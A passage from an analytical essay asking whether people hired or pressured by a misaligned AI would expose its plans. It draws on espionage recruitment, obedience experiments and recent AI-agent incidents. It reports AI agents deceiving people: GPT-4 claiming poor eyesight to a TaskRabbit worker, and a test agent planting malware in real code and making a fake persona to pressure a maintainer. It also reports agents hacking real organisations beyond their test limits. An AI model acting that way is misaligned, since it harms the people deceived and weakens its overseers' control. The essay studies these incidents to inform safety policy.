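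In separate police figures, almost 50 children had reported an approach by May 2025, according to ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment* (2025). By December 2026 the number was 285, according to InternetUA's *Росія вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (2026). The rise suggests that the campaign works, although Russian recruiters may also have contacted more children.

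InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) cites the SBU as saying that Russia recruited 365 Ukrainian minors between 2024 and 2026, about 26.4% of everyone it recruited. That implies about 1,380 recruits of all ages. These numbers don't establish a reporting rate, because they leave out children who neither reported an approach nor accepted one. If there were no such children, the 285 who reported would be 44% of those approached, which would be remarkably high.

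But the calculation leaves out every child who ignored the message or blocked the sender, and they may well be the largest group. If 5,000 children did that, the reporting rate falls to 5%. The SBU can count only the recruits it knows about, and the police figure may not include children who used the chatbot. The adult numbers also leave out people who ignored or blocked the recruiter, so 18,000 reports would be a large share if recruiters had contacted 50,000 people, but a very small one if they had contacted two million.

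The subjects of the reports are more informative. A breakdown printed beside the SBU's email figures for 2025 lists 4,985 messages about offers to pay for arson and 269 about offers to pay for planting explosives. (The categories add up to 9,483, but the SBU says it passed 6,983 emails to its officers, so at least one number is wrong.) Anyone would recognize these jobs as crimes, and the list has no category for odd but innocent-looking errands. Perhaps recruiters mostly ask for arson, or perhaps the SBU files errands under another category. Still, the breakdown is roughly what one would expect if people report the offers they recognize as criminal and don't report the rest.

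In the Ternopil region, a pupil went to a police officer a few days after officers gave a talk at her school. LB.ua reports that her information prevented a crime and identified the handler. The SBU and police have also given awards to teenagers who refused and reported, including four described in the SBU's *SSU and National Police award another four teenagers for thwarting FSB’s attempts*.

The campaign continued anyway, and the SBU recorded 870 attacks in the same year that the chatbot received its 13,398 messages. A report usually exposes one approach, and the recruiter can try somebody else. The campaign as a whole is common knowledge in Ukraine, but most of the people directing it are in Russia, where Ukrainian police can't arrest them. The fourth premise fails here because the warnings reach nobody who can stop the campaign.

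### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On February 13, 2017, Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. He went to airport staff for help and died on the way to a hospital. Both women said they had thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show.

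They had met some of the men who hired them, so they were not recruited entirely at a distance, but they said they had no idea who the men really were. Otherwise, their case is the clearest example of helpers who carried out the central act of a plan and said they knew nothing about the plan.

Malaysian police used airport camera footage to find both women within three days. Prosecutors accused four North Korean men of organizing the murder, but the men had flown out of the country on the day of the attack, and Malaysia never tried them.

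The women went on trial for murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. Prosecutors argued that the women had hurried to wash their hands afterwards, which suggested they knew the liquid was poisonous. In August 2018 the judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough that they had to present a defense. But in March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without explaining why, and the judge released her without acquitting her. In April Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury, and left prison the following month.

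So no court ever decided whether the women had believed in the prank. If they had, neither of them had anything to report before the attack. The case shows that this explanation was plausible enough that prosecutors settled for much less than a murder conviction. It doesn't prove that someone can commit a murder without knowing it, although people often cite it as proof.

The arrests helped reveal who was behind the killing. The footage and the women's statements pointed to the North Korean men, and within weeks the world's press was treating the death as a state assassination. But by the time the investigation reached beyond the helpers, Kim was dead and the suspected organizers had gone home.

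### Money mules and laptop hosts

Money mules, who let criminals move stolen money through their bank accounts, do work that looks much more ordinary than arson. The FBI distinguishes mules who don't know they are helping criminals from those who ignore obvious warning signs and those who knowingly take part. It's hard to say how many belong in each group, because mules who knew have good reason to deny it.

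Banks are much better placed than mules to notice money laundering. A mule sees a few payments and hears a plausible story, while the bank can see that an account which normally receives one salary a month has suddenly taken in money from six strangers and sent it abroad the same day. The bank can also compare that pattern with thousands of others. In 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated an operation that drew on information from more than 2,800 banks and other financial institutions. Police identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, and arrested 1,013 people. They found about 23 mules for every recruiter identified, and even a recruiter may know little about who stole the money.

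North Korea also depends on helpers in the United States. Its IT workers use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and need someone in the country to receive the laptops their employers send and keep them running. Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona for about three years. The scheme placed workers at 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. When the FBI searched her house in October 2023, it found more than 90 laptops. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

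Chapman knew that at least parts of the work were illegal, because she had told the people she worked with that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents, but she carried on. There don't seem to be any figures on how many hosts suspected something or went to the police. Many employers also missed the scheme, and 309 of them hired someone through this one house. Some catch on quickly, however. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 noticed malicious software loading on the laptop of a new employee, who turned out to be North Korean, and cut off the machine within about half an hour.

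These cases support the idea that outsiders can notice a scheme even when the helper is unaware of it, but the outsiders who noticed had records to check and a reason to check them. A neighbor who saw a lot of parcels arriving at Chapman's house would have had no particular reason to think of North Korea. If an AI hired people for equally dull-looking tasks, banks and employers would probably be better placed to notice than neighbors.

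### Catching a helper and exposing a plan

An arrest can end one person's part in a plan without revealing much about the rest. Only one case in ICCT's data involved operatives of the Russian security services, and nine more involved people with ties to them. These figures cover the people who carried out attacks, so they don't show how often investigators identified a handler. No one seems to have published that number.

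Some people in these networks have been caught or identified, while others have got away. In September 2025 Serbian police arrested 11 people over a series of provocations in France and Germany, such as leaving pigs' heads outside mosques. A twelfth man, who had reportedly trained them, is still at large. In Poland, three people blew up a railway line in November 2025 and crossed into Belarus straight afterwards. Journalists at VSquare and partner outlets say they identified the ringleader of another network, which sent explosive parcels across Europe. Schuurman finds that the Russian networks are strictly layered, much like the compartmentalized weapons programs, but that Russian officers have sometimes been careless enough to reveal a direct link to their own service.

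Kevin Riehle, a scholar of Russian intelligence, argues in The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) that the usual description of these recruits as "disposable" draws attention away from those whom nobody has identified and who are moving on to more complex work. If he is right, a long list of arrests is weak evidence that the authorities have found most of the network.

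An arrested helper could help investigators more against an AI than against Russia. A Russian officer is safe in Russia even after investigators learn his name. But if a helper's messages or payments led back to an account at an AI company, the company could read the records and shut the system off. This would not work if the AI were running beyond its developer's control.

The investigators would also have to ask whether the handler was an AI. A suspect who says that a stranger online paid him to do it sounds like thousands of other suspects, and detectives would naturally suspect a criminal gang or a foreign state. They might close the case once they had convicted him.

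Suppose police catch one helper in five, about the share of attacks they prevented in Europe, and one arrest in twenty leads them to the organizer in time. The second number is invented. Each helper then has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, so the simple formula gives the same 63% chance of exposure as before for 100 independent helpers. If only one arrest in a hundred leads to the organizer, the chance falls to 18%, even though police catch just as many people.

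## Experiments on whether people refuse or report

Ukraine can count the people who report a Russian recruiter, but not those who just delete the message. Most real cases have this gap. Researchers can rarely observe the insiders who decide to keep quiet (Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr, 2016). In an experiment, researchers know who received a request, so they can calculate what share complied, refused or reported.

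The experiment closest to the tripwire argument is a study published in 2012 by the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange, which didn't involve AI. An experimenter told students about made-up plans for research on sensory deprivation, which means cutting people off from sight and sound. He said earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He then asked each student to write a message encouraging other students to sign up, without mentioning the bad effects. To report the research, students only had to tick a box on a form from the university's ethics committee and put it in a mailbox.

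The psychologists also asked a separate group of students what they would do in this situation.

| Response | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 76.5% | 3.6% |
| Refused but did not report | 14.1% | 31.9% |
| Reported | 9.4% | 64.5% |

The share of people who predicted they would report was about seven times the share who actually reported, so surveys are a very bad way to estimate how many people would expose a plan. If helpers decided independently, the chance that at least one of three would report is 96% at the predicted rate and 26% at the actual rate.

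Still, 9.4% is high compared with most of the rates in Grimes's and others' models. If ten people each have a 9.4% chance of reporting, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does, the same as for 100 people who each have a 1% chance.

The figure comes from only 14 students, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%. The psychologists also excluded 11 of the 160 participants because they had become suspicious about the study. That is normal practice, since someone who sees through the cover story isn't facing the choice. But the tripwire argument relies on suspicious people, so it is a little awkward that the best experiment on reporting had to exclude them.

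The students who reported didn't differ from the rest on the personality traits the psychologists measured. If that is right, a recruiter would struggle to tell in advance who would speak up. But so few students reported that the study could have detected only large differences.

### What makes people more likely to refuse

There is much more evidence on refusing than on reporting, and the best known comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale. In 1961 and 1962 he had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a man electric shocks of increasing strength whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was acting and received no shocks. Milgram ran many versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines their results. The table counts volunteers as refusing if they stopped before the highest voltage.

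| Version | Refused |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room, crying out | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Victim in the same room | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the volunteer to carry on alone | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers refuse first | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Volunteer reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 3 of 40 (8%) |

Each group was small, but all of these differences held up when Haslam and colleagues analyzed 740 volunteers together. Dolinski and Grzyb later tested two of the differences on 160 people in Poland by varying who was in the room with the participant. People again obeyed more when the experimenter was present and less when the victim was.

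Some critics think Milgram's volunteers realized the shocks were fake. Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* reanalyzes his data and finds that most volunteers said they had believed the shocks were real. Those who obeyed and those who refused believed this to a similar degree.

The client's distance should make it easier for an AI's helper to refuse. But the victims are out of sight too, and the helper's task is probably indirect, like that of the volunteers who only read out questions, almost all of whom carried on to the end. A helper who works alone also never sees anyone else refuse. Two dissenters made more difference than anything else in the table, which is one argument for giving gig workers somewhere to discuss odd jobs with each other.

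Embarrassment may be part of why Milgram's volunteers kept going. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that compared versions of his experiment by whether volunteers had to confront the experimenter in order to stop. An average of 55% continued to the end in versions that required a confrontation, compared with 11% in versions that didn't. Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment used the usual face-to-face setup but ended at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 36 of 40 people continued to the last switch.

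Someone hired through an app can refuse without confronting anybody, simply by not replying. Refusal could therefore be much more common online than in Milgram's laboratory, but it would do little to expose a plan if the people who stop replying tell nobody.

The client might not need much prestige either. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) recruited people online and told some of them that the shocks were part of a marketing test instead of scientific research. Neither this nor moving the experiment out of the university significantly changed obedience.

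Refusal rates also depend heavily on the request. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), researchers told people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30% obeyed throughout. Writing a cheerful message to fellow students mostly doesn't feel wrong in the moment the way insulting a struggling person does, even if the message could lead to more harm.

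### Hired to cheat for somebody else

In an experiment in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people earned a small bonus for carrying out a stranger's written instructions. An AI's helpers would be closer to these people than to Milgram's volunteers, who obeyed an authority.

In the first version, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Writers earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number the agent reported, so they could earn more by asking the agent to lie, and some explicitly did. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to AI models. Each human agent worked through four sets of instructions, and the researchers then picked one set at random and paid the agent up to 50 cents for matching what its writer had wanted.

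The second version used taxes. Agents declared a stranger's earnings, 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross, and some writers asked their agent to declare nothing. The press release, Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives the share of agents who fully carried out the most dishonest instructions:

| Task | Human agents | Machine agents |
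|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

Most people gave up some money rather than cheat as much as a stranger asked them to, even though the harm was trivial and nobody was going to punish them. This supports the tripwire argument, because it suggests that many people have a conscience about work they do for others and act on it without prompting. It also suggests that some of this restraint is lost when a machine does the job instead. The machine figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they may not apply to current ones.

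But many of the people who "did not fully comply" still acted dishonestly. In the tax version, 35% of the human agents given the most dishonest instructions declared all the income, 39% declared part of it and 26% declared none. For machines, the shares were 35%, 4% and 61%. So humans were no more likely than machines to be completely honest, only more likely to declare part of the income instead of none. A helper who does only part of a harmful job might well ruin it, but would share some of the blame and so have a reason to keep quiet afterwards.

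Refusals can help expose a plan even when the people who refuse don't go out of their way to report it. If 42% of people accept a dishonest job, filling five such jobs means asking about 12 people on average, so 12 people know about the request instead of five. If each of them reports at the 9.4% rate from the sensory deprivation study, the chance of at least one report rises from 39% to 69%. The two rates come from very different experiments, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but refusals do raise the chance of a report whenever a client has to keep looking for someone willing.

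The low stakes limit what the experiment can tell us about a catastrophe. In the die-roll version, refusing cost an agent at most 50 cents, and only if the researchers happened to pick that set of instructions. A payment of $500 would presumably tempt more people. But the only harm was slightly less money for a research budget or a charity, and far more people would refuse to help kill someone. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. It also measured only what agents did with their instructions, not how many would have told someone.

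The agents also understood what they were being asked to do. One of the instructions ended with "please cheat for the maximum". Köbis and colleagues found signs that people are much less honest when nobody has to spell out the wrongdoing, although they found this in the people giving instructions. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reports to a simple program by writing explicit rules, about 75% asked for honesty. When they only had to turn a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, about 15% chose full accuracy. If helpers are at all similar, they will resist a vague task less than an openly dishonest one.

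### When a machine gives the orders

People might refuse more often if they knew their client was a machine, but the evidence so far is thin. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland repeated a shortened version of Milgram's experiment with a robot in charge, and Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people pressed every button. So did 18 of 20 in a comparison group with a human professor in charge. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

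A later experiment at SWPS University did find that people obeyed a robot less often than a human. Participants had the dull job of changing file extensions, and 63% obeyed a robot supervisor, compared with 75% for a human one. They also worked more slowly for the robot, taking 82 seconds per file instead of 23. The task could not have harmed anyone, so boredom seems a likelier reason for disobeying than conscience. In both experiments the robot was in a university laboratory, so participants may have been obeying the university as much as the robot.

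A chatbot is a more realistic client than a robot. In the last of the six studies in *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o told people to cheat when reporting die rolls. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI cheated more. They also tended to be less agreeable and to use AI less critically. This suggests that some people are much more willing than others to cheat when a chatbot tells them to, which matters because an AI's helpers would be people who had accepted its jobs, and they may be more compliant than the average participant in an experiment.

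### Whether an AI can talk people into acting

Many experiments have found that AI can change people's opinions, but a misaligned AI would need its recruits to do things, such as carry a parcel. Two large British studies from 2026 measured actions as well as opinions.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models spend about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition. A comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

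The effect was concentrated among people who had supported the cause from the start, so the AI mostly got supporters to do something they hadn't yet done. Very few people would support a catastrophe, so these numbers probably overstate how easily an AI could recruit knowing accomplices. They may be a better guide to how easily it could recruit unwitting helpers, who need only believe that they are supporting something worthwhile.

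*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with professional fundraisers whose firm had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is cheap and kind, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI could get someone to do something they thought was wrong. In both studies, people presumably thought that what the AI wanted them to do was right.

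Two other results from the fundraising paper matter for the tripwire argument. In its experiments on political opinions, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to. An unwitting helper might therefore fail to spot a false story about what a job was for. More encouragingly, persuasion faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. On political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A helper whom an AI had talked into something might have second thoughts once the conversations stopped, and could then report it.

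Neither study tested whether an AI could talk someone out of reporting. That question seems more important than whether an AI can raise money, and researchers could test it safely with a harmless cover story and a reporting form like the one in the sensory deprivation study.

### From the laboratory to an exposure rate

Using the 9.4% of students who reported as the per-person exposure rate for unwitting helpers would be a serious mistake. Every student in that study heard that earlier participants had panicked, so none had to work out that something was wrong. If only one helper in ten notices a problem and 9.4% of those report it, the rate falls to just under 1%, and 100 independent helpers have a 61% chance of producing at least one report. If one in a hundred notices, that chance falls to 9%. These noticing rates are invented, because none of these experiments measured how often people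 become suspicious of a task that looks innocent.

The students also had an unusually easy way to report. The form told them what counted as a violation and which committee would deal with it. A survey of employees described in The Psychologist suggests that such guidance matters. Its researchers advised employers to teach staff what counts as enough evidence, stop colleagues from dismissing people's concerns, and make staff more confident that speaking up can change something. Many gig workers have no such form or committee.

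Some differences, though, suggest that the experiment understates how often people would report. The students had to decide during a single session, without talking to anyone they trusted. The store clerk in the Fort Dix case spoke to his family first and called the police the next day, so in a laboratory he might have counted as someone who complied. A helper whose job takes weeks has many chances to mention it to someone.

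Anyone who understood that a plan would cause a catastrophe would also have a far stronger motive to report it than these students had. If that person knew whom to call, a reporting rate of 9.4% seems much too low. No ethics board would approve an experiment to check this. Confidence that the rate would be higher rests mostly on people's predictions of what they would do, which were badly wrong in the sensory deprivation study. Predictions about Milgram's experiment were wrong too. Psychiatrists who read his plan expected roughly one person in a thousand to go to the highest voltage, but 25 of the first 40 who could hear the victim did.

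Accomplices who knew the plan would be more willing to tolerate it than ordinary people, because anyone appalled by it would have dropped out on learning of it. Helpers would therefore probably be most likely to report the plan when they first understand it, and an easy, well-known place to call would matter most then.

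## AI agents that already hire and pressure people

The first well-known case of an AI hiring a stranger occurred during testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing what the model could do in the world, with a researcher carrying out its commands on web pages. GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

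The worker suspected the truth and asked about it directly, but had no way to check the answer. Since then, AI agents have begun hiring people openly, and a few have pressured people who stood in their way. These cases are few and recent, but they involve real AI clients rather than human handlers or laboratory robots.

### Job posts on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026 and shows its job posts to anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 posts visible on February 20, covering roughly the site's first two weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the posts offered under $10. Workers could do over 90% of the jobs from anywhere, so few jobs gave an AI the physical presence it most obviously lacks.

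Software submitted 99 of the posts (32.7%), 52 through the site's interface for programs and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, because a person can write a script or approve each step. The timing does suggest automation, since the busiest of these accounts published 20 posts, typically 28 seconds apart. Another account posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a coding tool and perhaps without the developer's knowledge. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence that some agents were acting on their own.

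Workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them. The site labeled the client as human in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that software had submitted. Sometimes the wording suggested that the client was an AI agent. A client named Clawdia wanted someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 7:30 one evening. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained that it needed a body. But a person could have written either post as a joke.

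The two researchers sorted the posts independently and found six kinds of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. They attribute the clearest cases to malicious people using the site, not to misaligned AIs.

The researchers then tested whether simple screening could catch these posts. Seven rules, based mostly on telltale words and on the price and number of workers, flagged 52 posts (17.2%), of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one a false alarm. This is encouraging because a marketplace could run such rules for almost nothing.

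The result probably overstates how well the rules work. The researchers wrote them after labeling the posts and tested them on the same posts, so the rules may do worse on new ones. The posts in their six categories also add up to 35, not 51. And they had marked the Pepsi delivery as relevant to security, so the single false alarm partly reflects a broad idea of what counts as suspicious. With an idea that broad, a marketplace that investigates every odd errand will spend most of its time on harmless ones.

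The rules mainly detect fraud, which is often apparent from a post's wording. A harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking errands would be much harder to catch this way. Comparing posts seems more promising. The busiest account had used three display names, but the researchers could still connect its 20 posts because the site had given the account a fixed ID. They used only public data, while the marketplace can also see payments and private messages.

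### Who refused, suspected or reported

People viewed the 303 posts 568,948 times. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications, although their own breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The median post received 29 applications. These figures don't show how many people refused, grew suspicious or reported a job. Someone who viewed a post and didn't apply may have thought the job was criminal or that $10 was too little.

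Comparing applications across posts is slightly more informative. The one post that sought help getting around a login check received 79 applications, and a post linked to the impersonation jobs received 72. Both are well above the median, so the requests didn't put everyone off. But people who apply for dozens of jobs may not read each post closely, and some might have backed out after learning more.

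Publicly advertising a job gives more people a chance to report it than hiring someone privately does. The median post had 695 views. If each view came from a different person, and each person had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a harmful post, the chance of at least one report would be 50%. On a site like this, the people who only see a harmful job could together be more likely to expose it than the person who takes it.

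A report still has to reach someone who acts on it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that posts openly seeking fraudulent accounts in bulk stayed up for their full run, and they saw no sign of moderation on the site. Either none of the viewers reported these posts or the site ignored the reports. The marketplace's complaint records could show which, and publishing the number of complaints would be an easy way to learn something about the per-person exposure rate.

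It is also unclear how much work people did. Clients had filled at most 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 listed no hired worker, which suggests this may have happened to others too.

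Workers who feel cheated have a reason to talk, and some RentAHuman users have publicly called the site a scam. Such complaints could help expose a harmful plan if the client paid badly. But most would be about money, and they could make the rare complaint about a dangerous job harder to notice.

The marketplace was still operating in late 2026. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, up from about 539,000 in its first two weeks. It suggested hiring people to inspect a shop, collect a package or document an event. Creating a profile takes little effort, so the total doesn't show how many people were working. The jobs are usually short, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). Workers on short jobs have little time to become suspicious and usually have no colleagues to ask.

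### Would legal liability make helpers speak up?

Someone who realizes they have helped an AI commit a crime may wonder whether reporting it will get them arrested. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines this mainly under English law. A person tricked into unknowingly committing a criminal act is an "innocent agent". In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she handed to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

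A court can convict someone of assisting a crime only if they knew the essential facts about it, so most unwitting helpers would be innocent. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking might still be guilty, since courts can treat willful ignorance as knowledge.

Krook worries that nobody would then be responsible, because the AI is not a legal person, its user may not have intended any crime, and its developer may not have foreseen one. Part of Krook's answer is to make workers liable in some circumstances. In the paper's conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, meaning that even someone who was careful and meant no harm could be liable. In discussing workers, however, Krook describes a milder rule, a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. For example, a worker who agreed to receive a huge transfer of money without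 making any checks would be negligent.

Krook doesn't discuss how either rule would affect reporting, but their effects would probably differ a lot. Under strict liability, a worker who discovers the truth after finishing the job is already liable, so going to the police means confessing. The history of cartels suggests that this would strongly discourage reporting. In Peru, nobody applied for leniency while companies that confessed could still face criminal prosecution.

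Suppose ten helpers realize afterwards that a job was harmful, and each has a 9.4% chance of reporting it, the rate in the experiment on sensory deprivation. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 63%. If fear of prosecution cut each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 18%. The 2% figure is invented, but the example shows how a law meant to make workers careful could make a plan less likely to be exposed.

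A duty of care could instead encourage reporting early on. People who know they might have to justify taking a job have a reason to ask who is behind it, and asking can make them suspicious. A court could also treat reporting a doubtful job as evidence of reasonable care. The duty would still discourage reports from people who asked no questions and only later understood what they had done. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by protecting anyone who promptly reports a job they took without knowing its purpose.

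Protecting these people would also help investigators. Krook points out that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to blame the worker. But the worker may also be the best witness. If the agent told the worker that it had decided to do something other than what its user requested, those messages might be the only surviving evidence that the AI had acted against its instructions, and a worker afraid of being blamed might delete them.

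### The student and the fake accounts

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a person whose approval it needed, and failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI left the agents' internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

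In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could complete the challenge by getting malicious code into myNetwork, a free network-scanning program. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the mistake to the developer's email address, which used a web domain the agent had seen in the test environment. The agent created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted the malicious code as an improvement. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had to approve it.

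The first person known to have raised the alarm was a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. While looking for projects to work on to improve his résumé, he found the hidden malware and posted a public warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless. It then created a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and press the maintainer to accept the change.

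Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly (Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stuck to his warning. The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the code for security reasons.

The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. Demir had helped expose the attack, but he thought he was arguing with a human hacker, so he had no reason to contact an AI company or a testing laboratory. AISI, which could shut the agent down, learned of the problem separately. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

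So people stopped one attempt, but it was automated monitoring that stopped the agent. Without the monitoring, it might have tried someone else. AISI found that it had considered returning under a new identity after Demir challenged it.

This is good evidence that people can resist an AI agent's pressure, and that someone with no part in a plan can help stop it. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The code and the argument about it were public, Demir had the skills to test his suspicion, and his warning appeared where the maintainer would see it. Someone hired to collect a package can't run the errand in an isolated environment first. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

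The second account also shows how easily an AI can create the appearance of agreement. In Milgram's experiments, volunteers were far more likely to refuse after seeing two other people refuse. Demir faced social pressure in the opposite direction, because a single agent used two accounts that appeared to belong to different people to tell him he was wrong.

The incident is weaker evidence about how a misaligned AI would behave when trying to cause a catastrophe. The agent was trying to complete a task it had been given, and AISI had misconfigured some runs, which made the intended solution seem impossible. The agent also may not have understood that its targets were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

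### Other people who got in an agent's way

Krook describes an earlier case in which a coder rejected an AI agent's code in February 2026, and the agent, named Rathbun (Milli Chronicle, 2026), wrote and published a personal attack on him. The coder believed it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. He described the episode on his blog instead, so the agent's pressure drew wide attention to a rejection that few people would otherwise have heard about.

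Agents can also get their way by persisting. Another agent submitted changes to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora Linux, and a maintainer accepted one that didn't appear to fix the bug it was supposed to fix. When other maintainers objected to the agent's faulty changes, it gave one plausible justification after another until they gave in. It could keep replying for longer than a busy volunteer wanted to argue, so it didn't need to be especially convincing.

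People may not notice what an agent does when it doesn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests, starting in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic got in touch with two of the organizations, and neither had detected the activity. These few cases fit the idea that an AI is easier to catch when it has to persuade a person than when it can act alone.

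They don't provide a rate, however, because if a maintainer had accepted an agent's malicious code without suspecting anything, the case would probably still be unknown. Most of these people were also experienced programmers whose work, unlike that of gig workers, includes checking what strangers send them.

### Where a suspicious worker could report

The marketplace is the most obvious place for a worker to report a job, because it can see the client's account, find the client's other jobs and stop a payment. But it may not act, since Mehta and Deshkumar found little moderation on RentAHuman in its first weeks. GitHub did better in the AISI incident, suspending an agent's account over malicious projects while the tests were still running and later suspending the fake personas that Reuters had identified.

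The company that built the AI agent could shut it off, but the worker usually won't know which company that is. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend requiring marketplaces to label jobs from AI agents accurately. Those labels could also name the developer and include a link for reporting concerns.

The police are the right place to report a threat or an obvious crime, though they can do less about an errand that is strange but legal. A worker can also submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, which includes *Incident 1633*, on the AISI tests. Researchers can learn from these reports later, but nobody should rely on the database to stop a plan in progress.

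Several laws and proposals protect people who report dangers from AI, but they mainly concern staff:

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Position of someone hired by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect from January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents | Not protected, but can submit a report |
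| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules from August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and the self-employed | Possibly protected, if the report concerns a breach that the directive covers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Probably not protected unless an AI company hired them |

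The Californian law is more useful to outsiders than its whistleblower section suggests, because it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report "critical safety incidents". But the definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has already occurred, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A worker who is uneasy about a delivery has seen none of these, though a report would be most valuable before any harm occurred.

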